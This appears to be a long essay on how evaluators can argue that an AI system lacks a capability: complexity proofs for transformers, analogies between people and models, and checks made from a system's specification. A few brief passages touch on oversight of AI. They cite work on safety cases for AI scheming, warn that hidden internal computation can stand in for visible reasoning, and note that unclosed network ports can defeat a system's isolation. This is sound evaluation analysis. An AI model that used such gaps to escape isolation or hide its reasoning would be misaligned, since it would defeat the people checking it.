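The proof of what longer chains make possible constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Each token records one step of the machine, and at each step the transformer looks back through the chain to find what the machine last wrote at the current place on each tape. Imitating t steps therefore takes about t tokens. The construction uses slightly idealised attention and a slightly more flexible version of the usual rescaling of numbers between layers.

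*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for circuits, that a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates with T tokens of chain of thought. The proof that a chain adds power needs no unproved assumption if the numbers inside the model have a fixed length, but it does need one in the log-precision setting. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer with no limit on its chain can simulate any Turing machine.

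The length of a chain of thought can be a required component. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers have proved few such requirements, but reports a 2025 result by Amiri and colleagues. They studied transformers in which each attention step looks at a single position, and proved that multiplying numbers, finding a median or telling whether a count is odd requires a chain whose length grows at least in proportion to the input's. The number of tokens is thus like running time on an ordinary computer. *LLM Complexity* (2026) uses this analogy to rank tasks by how accuracy rises with the number of tokens, and finds that models agree more on this ranking than on one based on peak accuracy.

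These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but a trained model may not have them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that models were 10,000 to 350,000 times slower than conventional programs on formal tasks and succeeded less often as the tasks took more steps. In most of its comparisons, longer reasoning was also associated with lower success, though this may be because models write more when a task is harder.

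### Removing the chain

A given model can answer perfectly well without a chain even when the chain is necessary in theory. The exclusions in the table of problems are worst-case results, so no single-pass transformer gets every input right, but one could still get nearly all of them right. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore study what accuracy is possible on average. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it, and prove that no transformer can exceed the ceiling without the content of its chain, regardless of its training.

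This ceiling applies to more than immediate answers. Any procedure that runs the model a fixed number of times is still a fixed-depth circuit, so asking ten times and taking a vote doesn't get past it. Filling the chain with dots doesn't either, because the dots give the model more positions to compute with but no more steps in sequence. A model that feeds internal states back into itself, without writing readable text, has the same ceiling if it does so a fixed number of times. If the number of repetitions grows with the input, they can substitute for a written chain. An evaluator who sees no written reasoning therefore can't assume that the model has no equivalent.

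He and colleagues tested this on a version of the cups problem that uses 60 of the possible rearrangements, so a random guess is right 1.67% of the time (1/60). For long enough lists of instructions, the ceiling is no better than guessing, again assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Small four-layer transformers trained to write the running result after each instruction got every list right, up to 128 instructions. When He and colleagues replaced these running results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

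They also tried the task on Qwen3, a family of openly available language models. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time on lists of four instructions and 29% of the time on lists of eight, and no Qwen3 model exceeded 7.5% on longer lists. Without the chain, none exceeded 3%. A chain makes the task possible for a suitable transformer, but these models still mostly failed at it.

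He and colleagues take that last result as confirming the theorem, but I think it is weak evidence. The lists had at most 16 instructions, and the theorem applies only to long enough lists. The models also did equally badly without a chain on two easier kinds of rearrangement that fixed-depth circuits can solve perfectly, so the ceiling can't explain those failures. Even the small transformers trained without a chain reached only 25% on one of the easier kinds, because training didn't find the circuit that solves it. So a model's failure without a chain doesn't show that the task requires one.

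The same caution applies to ordinary mathematics problems. In tests by He and colleagues, erasing the chain of thought lowered models' scores on two sets of competition problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. But nobody knows how well a transformer could do on those problems without a chain, so the drop shows how much these models relied on their chains, not that every transformer would need one.

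### From one token to a whole agent

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) mistakenly applies the limits of a single pass through a language model to whole AI agents, which use such a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Its argument starts from the amount of computation in a pass. For an input of N tokens, a transformer performs on the order of N² × d operations, where d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. In the paper's measurements, a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens, however hard the question was.

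They infer that a model can't correctly carry out a task that takes more operations than this. Their theorem is that if a prompt of length N contains a task whose complexity is n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They cite as proof the time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less.

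The requirement premise is sound, since a system can't finish a task that takes a million steps if it can perform only a thousand. The absence premise is false for any model that writes at length, because N² × d is roughly the amount of computation in one pass, and each new token takes another pass. In yonkeltron's forum thread *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compares the argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. hwayne adds that with enough tokens a model could solve any problem that a computer can. This is true of suitable idealised transformers but not of real ones with limited memory.

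The Sikkas' examples illustrate the problem. One is to list all 2ᵏ strings of k tokens that can be made from a set of two tokens. A model runs at least 1,024 passes to list the 1,024 strings of length ten, so its computation grows with the list. For large k, the list is too long for any computer to print. The Sikkas say the same limit applies to asking how many strings there are, but the answer is 2ᵏ, which takes very little work to compute.

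Another example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method, or one million for 100 × 100 matrices. But the prompt has to contain the matrices' 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million, and by the Sikkas' count a single pass performs more than enough operations. The time-hierarchy theorem shows that hard problems exist, but not that matrix multiplication is one of them. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes fewer than n³ multiplications.

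The Sikkas also argue that one agent can't check another's work on such tasks, because checking takes at least as long as solving. hwayne objects that checking is often much faster. For example, one can check whether C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B by picking a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so the probability that it passes 20 independent checks is less than one in a million.

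The argument is stronger for the Sikkas' other checking example, confirming that a route through a set of cities is the shortest possible, because nobody knows a fast method that always works. But the Sikkas count the steps for comparing every route, about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities. A standard method that builds up from shorter routes takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps, fewer than the operations their Llama model performs on 17 tokens.

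They briefly discuss models that reason at length before answering. Their view, which they describe as intuitive, is that the extra tokens don't help, for two reasons. The first is that each token still uses the same amount of computation as before, and may need more than one pass provides. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 proof answers this for every problem in P, since a transformer can split the work into steps small enough for one pass each. The second is that models have too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, which can be right. For example, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, so 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves, and a model with 100,000 tokens can't write them all out. But this limit depends on the token budget, and a large enough budget or a program that prints the moves would remove it.

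Tools are a larger omission, because the theorem explicitly covers agents, and an agent that can run code can have a processor multiply the matrices. The Sikkas mention composite systems only as a way to mitigate the limits. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore quotes Vishal Sikka telling *Wired* that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Given that concession, the claim covers only a language model that works on its own and writes too little for the task.

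### What a theorem supports

A theorem supports conclusions only about the exact system it describes. The TC⁰ bound implies that, if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a log-precision transformer that answers in a single pass can't follow every finite-state machine through arbitrarily long inputs. It doesn't show that a chatbot built on that transformer will lose track of twenty moves of five cups, because the chatbot can write out intermediate steps, and twenty moves may be few enough for one pass anyway.

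The verdict is usually also about the worst case, so one wrong answer at each large input size is enough to make it true. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns that the practical meaning of a related family of impossibility theorems needs careful discussion, and its title indicates that errors can be unavoidable in principle but very rare. This matters for dangerous capabilities because a system that can't solve every logical puzzle may still solve the ones an attacker needs to break into a particular network. To rule that out, an evaluator needs a limit on average accuracy over the problems the attacker would face, like the one for the 20-bit secret.

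Finally, theorems like the TC⁰ bound apply only to large enough inputs, and they don't specify how large. He and colleagues measured how many instructions each of their small transformers could follow without a chain. The limit was about 8 with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. The same theorem applies to all three models, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can follow 50 instructions in a single pass has to test it.

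## Requirements inferred by analogy

An unproven claim that a task requires a certain component usually comes from noticing that people rely on that component when they do the task, and inferring that anything else would need it too. For example, someone might infer that a system needs mental images to plan a journey because many people plan one by picturing the places they will pass. This inference fails even for people, since some who report having no mental images can still plan journeys.

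In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in how things are related to each other, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the case in question the target. When a requirement premise is inferred by analogy, the source is usually people and the target is an AI system.

1. In people, the capability depends on the component.
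2. The AI system resembles people in certain respects.
3. So in the AI system, too, the capability depends on the component.

This argument is invalid, unlike the component argument, because both premises can be true when the conclusion is false. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) reports that nobody has found an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference. Analogies are often meant only to show that a hypothesis deserves investigation. In a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran adds that people typically use analogies in fields they don't yet understand well enough to make stronger arguments. A comparison with people can therefore suggest which components to investigate, but it doesn't show that an AI system needs them.

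### What makes an analogy sound

Counting similarities doesn't show how strong an analogy is. John Stuart Mill proposed that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they share another is 0.9. But there is no settled way to count properties, and people can choose which ones to list to suit their conclusion. Extra similarity can also weaken an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the ancient planet is the better candidate for life because cold makes life less likely.

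The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table, with similarities between the two cases in the rows and the relations within each case in the columns.

| | People | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Answer questions about a story they have just heard | Answers questions about a story a user has just pasted in |
| Inferred similarity | Have to remember the story | Has to remember the story? |

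In 1966 Hesse proposed three conditions for a good analogy:

- The two cases share observable properties.
- The relations within the source are causal, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target.
- Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

Bartha thinks all three are too strict. The first would rule out analogies in mathematics, and the third depends on what counts as essential, which varies with the use of the analogy. Bartha's counterexample to the second is Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity. Franklin suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although nobody knew of a causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

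For requirement premises, though, the causal condition should be kept. Shoe size predicts reading ability among children because both increase with age, but this doesn't show that a machine needs large feet to read. Franklin's correlation was a good enough reason to try an experiment, which is what he asked for. Evaluators, by contrast, often turn to an inability argument because they can't run one.

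Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) replaces Hesse's conditions with two. The source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the inferred one, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. In the story example, the connection is clear in people, because the sound of the story has gone by the time the questions come and listeners can use only what they remember. That connection doesn't carry over to the model, which still has the whole text in its input when it answers.

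One sort of analogy is valid. If an evaluator knows that some factors P₁, …, Pₘ completely determine a feature Q, so that

Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ),

then two cases that agree on every factor must agree on Q. Suppose that whether someone has to remember a story depends only on whether the text is still available. Then a model with the text in its input is like a person with the book open, and neither has to remember it. Bartha points out that such rules are rarely available. Researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every property that might affect the result, and evaluators know even less about which differences between people and AI systems matter.

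Brain injuries provide some of the best evidence that a component is causally necessary in people. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, though he could still learn to trace a shape while watching his hand in a mirror. The operation is strong evidence that people need this part of the brain to remember events, but it is no evidence that a computer needs a counterpart, since a computer can save a record to a file.

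### Turing on what machines cannot do

Turing (1950) discussed objections that machines can do many things but will never do some particular thing, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. People now dispute whether language models can do the last of these.

Turing noted that critics usually offered no support for these claims, and suggested that they were generalising from experience. A person has seen thousands of machines, nearly all ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines must be like that. Thousands of examples are poor evidence about machines in general if they cover only a small part of the range of possible machines. Turing compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is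 silly to learn French.

He also attributed the pattern to most machines' small storage capacity. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was very rare. He argued that saying a machine can't behave in many different ways is just saying that it can't have much storage. The critics had correctly observed a limitation, but they attributed it to the nature of machines when it came from a component that engineers could enlarge.

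Inferring a requirement from people carries the same risk. Billions of people exist, but their brains are all built on roughly the same plan, so we can't learn from them which parts of it a differently built system could do without.

### Chess and human judgement

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, made one of the earliest detailed component arguments about computers. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher writing for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, named three human forms of information processing that digital computers lacked:

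- Fringe consciousness, a background awareness of a whole situation that draws attention to the promising parts of it.
- Essence/accident discrimination, the ability to separate what matters in a problem from what doesn't.
- Ambiguity tolerance, the ability to use context to cope with something unclear without first making it exact.

He then sorted intelligent activities into four types, two of which don't require these forms of processing. He argued that computers could be programmed for those two, but that significant progress in the others would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

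Chess was a leading example. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had beaten a former Connecticut champion, searched through possible moves and replies. Dreyfus argued that this worked less well in chess because the possibilities multiply so fast that a program has to discard most of them at each stage. On his account, human players narrow the possibilities through fringe consciousness, which directs them to the part of the board that matters before they work through particular moves.

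Dreyfus had good evidence about existing programs. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus reported that as of 1965 no program could play even amateur chess.

The flaw in the argument was the requirement premise. A player who can examine only a few positions a minute needs some way to find the promising ones, but a program can examine a very large number and discard many more by logic alone. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. If it then tries another move and finds a reply after which it loses its queen, it can skip all the other replies to that move, because the move is already worse than the first.

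This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, greatly reduces the number of positions the program has to examine. If every position offers 35 moves and the program looks six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, there are 35⁶ = 1,838,265,625 final positions. If the program tries the moves in the best order, it has to examine only 2 × 35³ − 1 = 85,749 of them to find a move just as good. Nothing in the procedure resembles awareness of the whole board, although a rough estimate of which moves are good helps the program try them in a better order.

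In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. This took forty years instead of the ten Simon had predicted, but Deep Blue was still a digital computer.

Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at MIT, had already attacked the inference in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He was especially amused by Dreyfus's later claim that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert described the general mistake as treating an inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could do the job. He also found Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess completely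 muddled.

Dreyfus may still have been right about what makes people good at chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to pick out promising moves, beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Something that does part of what fringe consciousness does is evidently very useful. But Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion by relying far more on search.

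One could defend the original verdict by saying that search isn't really playing chess. Turing had met this response too. He remarked that describing how a machine could do one of the supposedly impossible things rarely impresses anybody, because people think the method must be rather base. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can win at chess has no reason to care how it wins, though the method may matter to a theory of thought.

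### Birds without a neocortex

In mammals, much of what people regard as advanced thinking depends on the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue that birds lack. Around 1900, the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger interpreted most of the bird forebrain as an enlarged version of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the mammalian brain that he associated with instinct. This view suggested that birds could do little more than follow instincts, and the names for parts of the bird brain reflected it for much of the twentieth century.

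Experiments on corvids, the family that includes crows and jays, were hard to reconcile with that. In *Episodic-like Memory During Cache Recovery by Scrub Jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let jays hide peanuts and wax worms. Jays prefer the worms when they are fresh, and these birds had learned that worms are still good after four hours but rotten after 124. After four hours, the birds mostly searched where they had hidden worms, and after 124 hours, where they had hidden peanuts. The experimenters had removed the food before these tests, so smell couldn't have guided the search. The birds must have kept track of what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

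In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported that Betty, a New Caledonian crow, had repeatedly bent straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers later found that wild crows of the same species bend plant stems into tools. Betty's behavior is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed, because she may have been adapting a natural habit to a new material.

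Anatomists, meanwhile, had changed their minds about the bird brain. Jarvis and colleagues (2005), in *Avian Brains and a New Understanding of Vertebrate Brain Evolution*, presented new names for its parts, based on evidence that most of the bird forebrain is pallium, the embryonic region from which the mammalian neocortex grows. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds Have Primate-like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes corvids, have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Stacho and colleagues (2020), in *A Cortex-like Canonical Circuit in the Avian Forebrain*, traced nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls and found that fibres in sensory regions cross at right angles in a repeating pattern similar to the one in mammalian cortex.

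The original inference fails on either description of the component. If the component is a six-layered sheet, corvids lack it but can still remember what they hid and when, so that kind of memory doesn't require it. If it is a large number of neurons connected in a certain pattern, it may well be required, but corvids may have it. The anatomists were right that corvids lack the layers, but they couldn't tell whether the layers themselves mattered or only something that accompanies them in mammals. Corvid memory may therefore be another case of multiple realisability.

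### Thought generators and thought assessors

In February 2025, soon after the first models that reason at length before answering, Rafael Harth published *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* on the forum LessWrong. Harth argued that the human brain has a thought generator, which produces thoughts, and a thought assessor, which evaluates them, but that language models have only the generator. Harth concluded that forecasts of artificial general intelligence within ten years are probably wrong.

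Harth concedes that a generator can in principle do sequential reasoning, in which each step builds on the last. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof about chain of thought supports this, since its transformers have no separate assessor. The analogy has some appeal, though, because people working through a long problem notice when a step looks wrong and go back, and someone who couldn't do this would soon get lost.

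Given this concession, sequential reasoning doesn't strictly require a separate assessor. The remaining claim is a forecast that systems without one will still reason too unreliably or too expensively to match people within ten years. That could be true, but it depends on how fast training methods improve, which we can't learn from a comparison with the brain.

It is also unclear that current systems lack an assessor. If the component is a separate part of the architecture, a plain language model has none. If it is whatever evaluates a thought and acts on the result, several things could do the job:

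- The model can write that a step looks wrong and try another.
- A program can run the model's code and report the errors.
- A second model can choose the best of several answers.
- Developers can reward correct answers during training, which makes the model more likely to produce good steps in the first place.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a system can learn to reason by imitating successful reasoners. Successful reasoners often check their work in writing, so a model that imitates them may learn to check its own.

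Results since then count against the idea that the missing assessor is a serious obstacle to long reasoning. In July 2025, five months after Harth's post, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have four and a half hours to prove three results. Google DeepMind's system explored several solutions in parallel before answering, which some would count as assessment. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, AI systems have also helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

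None of this refutes Harth's estimate, because the ten years run until February 2035. Long forecasts also have other grounds. *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If that persists, Harth's forecast could be right even if language models never needed a separate assessor.

### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

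Evaluators also infer dependencies between skills. A teacher who wants to know whether a student understands haiku can ask for a definition, because a student who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains that asking someone to explain a principle is a quick way to judge their competence, even without any record of their past performance.

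*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this works for language models. It starts from the premise that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven) will give the wrong definition and get every example wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

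Let an interpretation of a concept be a rule that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and let H be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that anyone with an interpretation in H can answer correctly only if that interpretation is correct. If models can have interpretations outside H, a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

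Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | What the model had to do | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Judge whether an example fits the concept | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
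| Generate | Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 0.55 for classification, after doubling the error rate so that 1 means no better than guessing. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

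They also asked each model to produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later to classify what it had produced. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, with rates from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

People who can define a concept correctly can nearly always apply it. An evaluator might infer from this that any system must be able to apply a concept in order to define it. After seeing a model get several rhymes wrong, the evaluator would then conclude that it can't explain what a rhyme scheme is. GPT-4o is a counterexample, because it can explain a rhyme scheme despite failing at rhymes. More generally, an evaluator may see a system fail at something easy for people and wrongly conclude that it can't do something people find harder.

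There are reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test a group of people on the tasks, and used examples to argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same errors. Some of the answers are also debatable, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. And a model that classifies 72% of examples correctly has a weak version of the skill, so it isn't a clear case of having one skill without the other.

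Mancoridis and colleagues' automatic test for potemkins is harder to interpret. A model answers a question from an existing benchmark, writes related questions, answers those, and grades its own answers. The disagreement rate averaged 0.62, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing, and they call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. This might show confusion about what a cousin is, but someone who understands cousins can also miscount generations. If some disagreements are slips of this kind, the figure isn't strictly a lower bound. This test also ranks the models very differently from the other one. o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples in the other test, but scored 0.66 in this one.

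*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. It used SimpleToM, a set of short stories with questions about what a character knows and will do. In a typical story, a shopper might pick up a sealed packet of mouldy crisps. Models can usually tell that the shopper doesn't know about the mould, but may still predict that she will complain instead of paying. One Llama model answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly, but only 27.5% of those that required applying the answer.

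The gap was much smaller on another benchmark, at most 8.5 percentage points. On a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better at following how mental states change than at identifying them. Changing the prompt also closed part of the gap. So the dependency between these skills varies with the model, the test and the prompt, and an evaluator can't replace the human rule with one general rule for models.

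*Jagged Intelligence* describes this unevenness more broadly. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, whereas an AI system that solves advanced mathematics problems may fail at elementary ones. Tests designed for people also rely on unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. A lawyer who passes the bar exam can probably also do things the exam doesn't cover, because of how people usually learn enough law to pass, but a model may have learned it quite differently.

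### Four questions to put to an analogy

*Jagged Intelligence* also quotes a 2022 essay by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". The article's reason is that people have bodies, explore the world out of curiosity and care about the consequences of what they do. Human intelligence is too broad a capability to check, but someone might make a narrower claim, such as that a system can't give directions across a city because it has never moved around in one. An evaluator can ask four questions about this claim.

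1. Is the tie causal in people? Most people who give good directions have walked the streets, and walking did help them. But it helped by teaching them which streets connect. If they could have learned that in another way, the walking itself wasn't necessary.

2. Does the tie carry over? People learn a city by moving around it partly because memorising a street map is slow and dull. A language model can train on a huge number of written routes and street descriptions, so the reason why people depend on walking may not apply to it.

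3. Is there a counterexample? One is enough to refute a requirement that is supposed to hold for everything. A satnav gives directions and has never walked anywhere, and a person who has studied a map can manage too. It helps to look for counterexamples among unusual people, animals and simple machines before considering advanced AI.

4. Does the definition of the component refer to its function or its structure? A body that has walked the streets is a matter of structure and history, and a language model plainly lacks one. Knowledge of which streets connect is a functional component, and directions really do require it, or at least access to it. But having no body doesn't show that a model lacks this knowledge. To find out, an evaluator could tell the model that a bridge is closed and ask for another way across the river.

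## Checking for a component from outside

Asking a model for another way across the river is a behavioural test. An evaluator can also read the system's specification, which lists what its developers built and connected, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the amount of text it can take in, its tools, its memory and its network connections. Neither check requires knowing how the system works inside. A specification can show that a component is missing, but it cannot rule out that something else does the same job. A behavioural test checks whether the system can do that job, but the system can fail for reasons unrelated to the component.

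### What a specification settles

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives a simple example of an inability that follows from a specification. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, accepts only text as input, so no prompt can get it to process audio.

Other entries in a specification support similar conclusions, but each one leaves some alternatives open.

| Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
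|---|---|---|
| Accepts only text | The model can't hear a recording | Another program can transcribe the recording |
| Reads at most 8,000 tokens at a time | It can't take in a 100,000-token novel at once | It can read the novel in parts and keep notes |
| Has one billion weights of 16 bits each | It can't store more than two gigabytes of random data | It may know a great deal that takes less space |
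| Weights stay fixed after training | A conversation doesn't change the model | It can still use what it reads during that conversation |
| Has no tool for running code | It can't run a program itself | It can work through a short program in writing |
| Has no network connection | It can't contact another computer | A person can pass on its messages |

A specification describes the intended configuration, which may differ from the actual one. If an engineer forgot to close a port in a firewall, a system specified as isolated still has a connection. An evaluator who relies on a missing connection should therefore try to reach an outside server from inside the system.

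Cognitive functions are harder to check from a specification. Developers choose the number of layers and the tools, but training sets the weights, and most of what a model can do depends on the weights. A specification therefore doesn't list functions such as keeping track of what someone else believes.

### The global workspace

Language models seemed to lack a global workspace when people looked only at their design. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace as part of a theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel, and a small shared store, the workspace, makes a few pieces of information available to all of them. A component argument depends on what the workspace does, not on whether a system that has one is conscious. For example, someone might claim that solving unfamiliar problems in several steps requires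 a workspace, because each intermediate result has to reach whichever process needs it next.

According to *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), a number of people had observed that standard language models don't seem to have a global workspace. The design of a transformer gives good reasons to think so. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The stream resembles a shared store, but it is as wide as the input to the first layer, so it isn't clearly a bottleneck. Within a single pass, a layer can also influence later layers but gets nothing back from them, whereas in the theory, processes both write to the workspace and read from it.

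Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside trained models instead, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity would make the model more likely to write that token, now or later, on average across a thousand prompts. When one of these patterns is active, it indicates something the model is ready to mention, even if it never does. Only a few are strongly active at a time.

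When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the pattern for 9 became active, followed by the pattern for 7. In another experiment, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and that the country's currency before the euro was the franc, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the most active patterns left most basic abilities intact but impaired multi-step reasoning. So when a task is not routine, several processes seem to draw on the same few pieces of information, and providing such shared information is a large part of a workspace's function.

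Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out that nothing in the model's initial design separates a workspace from other processes, and that training doesn't explicitly promote one. They think the workspace emerged because it is useful, and compare the finding to the discovery that a model trained on written chess moves represents the chessboard internally.

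It is disputed whether this is a global workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model has no obviously separate input processes and that the sharing happens within a single pass rather than through loops. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that traditional workspaces involve both separate input processes and loops. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls the result a partial answer to the doubts about transformers' architecture.

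In another of the invited commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible. They are less sure that these form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. This is partly because the method picks out patterns with large effects on later output, so it would be less surprising if those patterns also had wide effects inside the model.

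Whether the design showed that a workspace was absent depends on how one defines a workspace. If it must be a distinct part that exchanges information with separate modules through loops, the specification shows that a standard transformer has no workspace within a single pass, and the new findings don't change that. If a workspace is anything that makes a few intermediate results widely available, the specification doesn't show whether a transformer has one, and there is now substantial evidence that training produced something that does this. An evaluator who can't look inside the model should claim only that the distinct part is absent.

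### A part that does nothing

The opposite mistake is to assume that a component does its job because developers built it in. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) studies small networks with a built-in workspace. In the main design, one module has information about who is holding each object, and another has information about where each person is. The network needs both to answer "Where is the football?", and the modules can communicate only through the workspace.

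Even if the network answers correctly, and fails when the researchers switch off the workspace, it could be working in two ways. The first module might send the name of the person holding the football, which the second module then looks up. Or the first module might send the answer itself, which the second only has to pass on.

To tell these apart, He and Wu replaced the message with one from a different story. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignores the new message, the network will answer "room". If it passes on a finished answer, the network will answer "kitchen". If it reads Bill's name and looks him up in its own memory, the network will answer "hospital".

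All three behaviours appeared in trained networks. One network hardly used its workspace. Two others would have had identical specifications and differed only in their training data, but one passed on finished answers and the other combined the message with its own memory. When the message was replaced, the four main networks gave the combined answer in 97% of cases.

Mistakenly crediting a system with a component matters less for an inability argument, because the mistake doesn't lead anyone to call a dangerous system safe. It does matter when an evaluator uses one system as evidence about another. If a network has a workspace but doesn't use it, its failure at a task doesn't show that a workspace wouldn't help with that task.

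### Performance and competence

A behavioural test avoids the problem of unlisted functions because it checks whether the system does the job, whichever part does it. But a system can perform below its competence in a test, as the vase expert does in a badly lit room, and the absence premise is about competence. Failing a test is therefore evidence that a component is missing only to the extent that a system with the component would be likely to pass.

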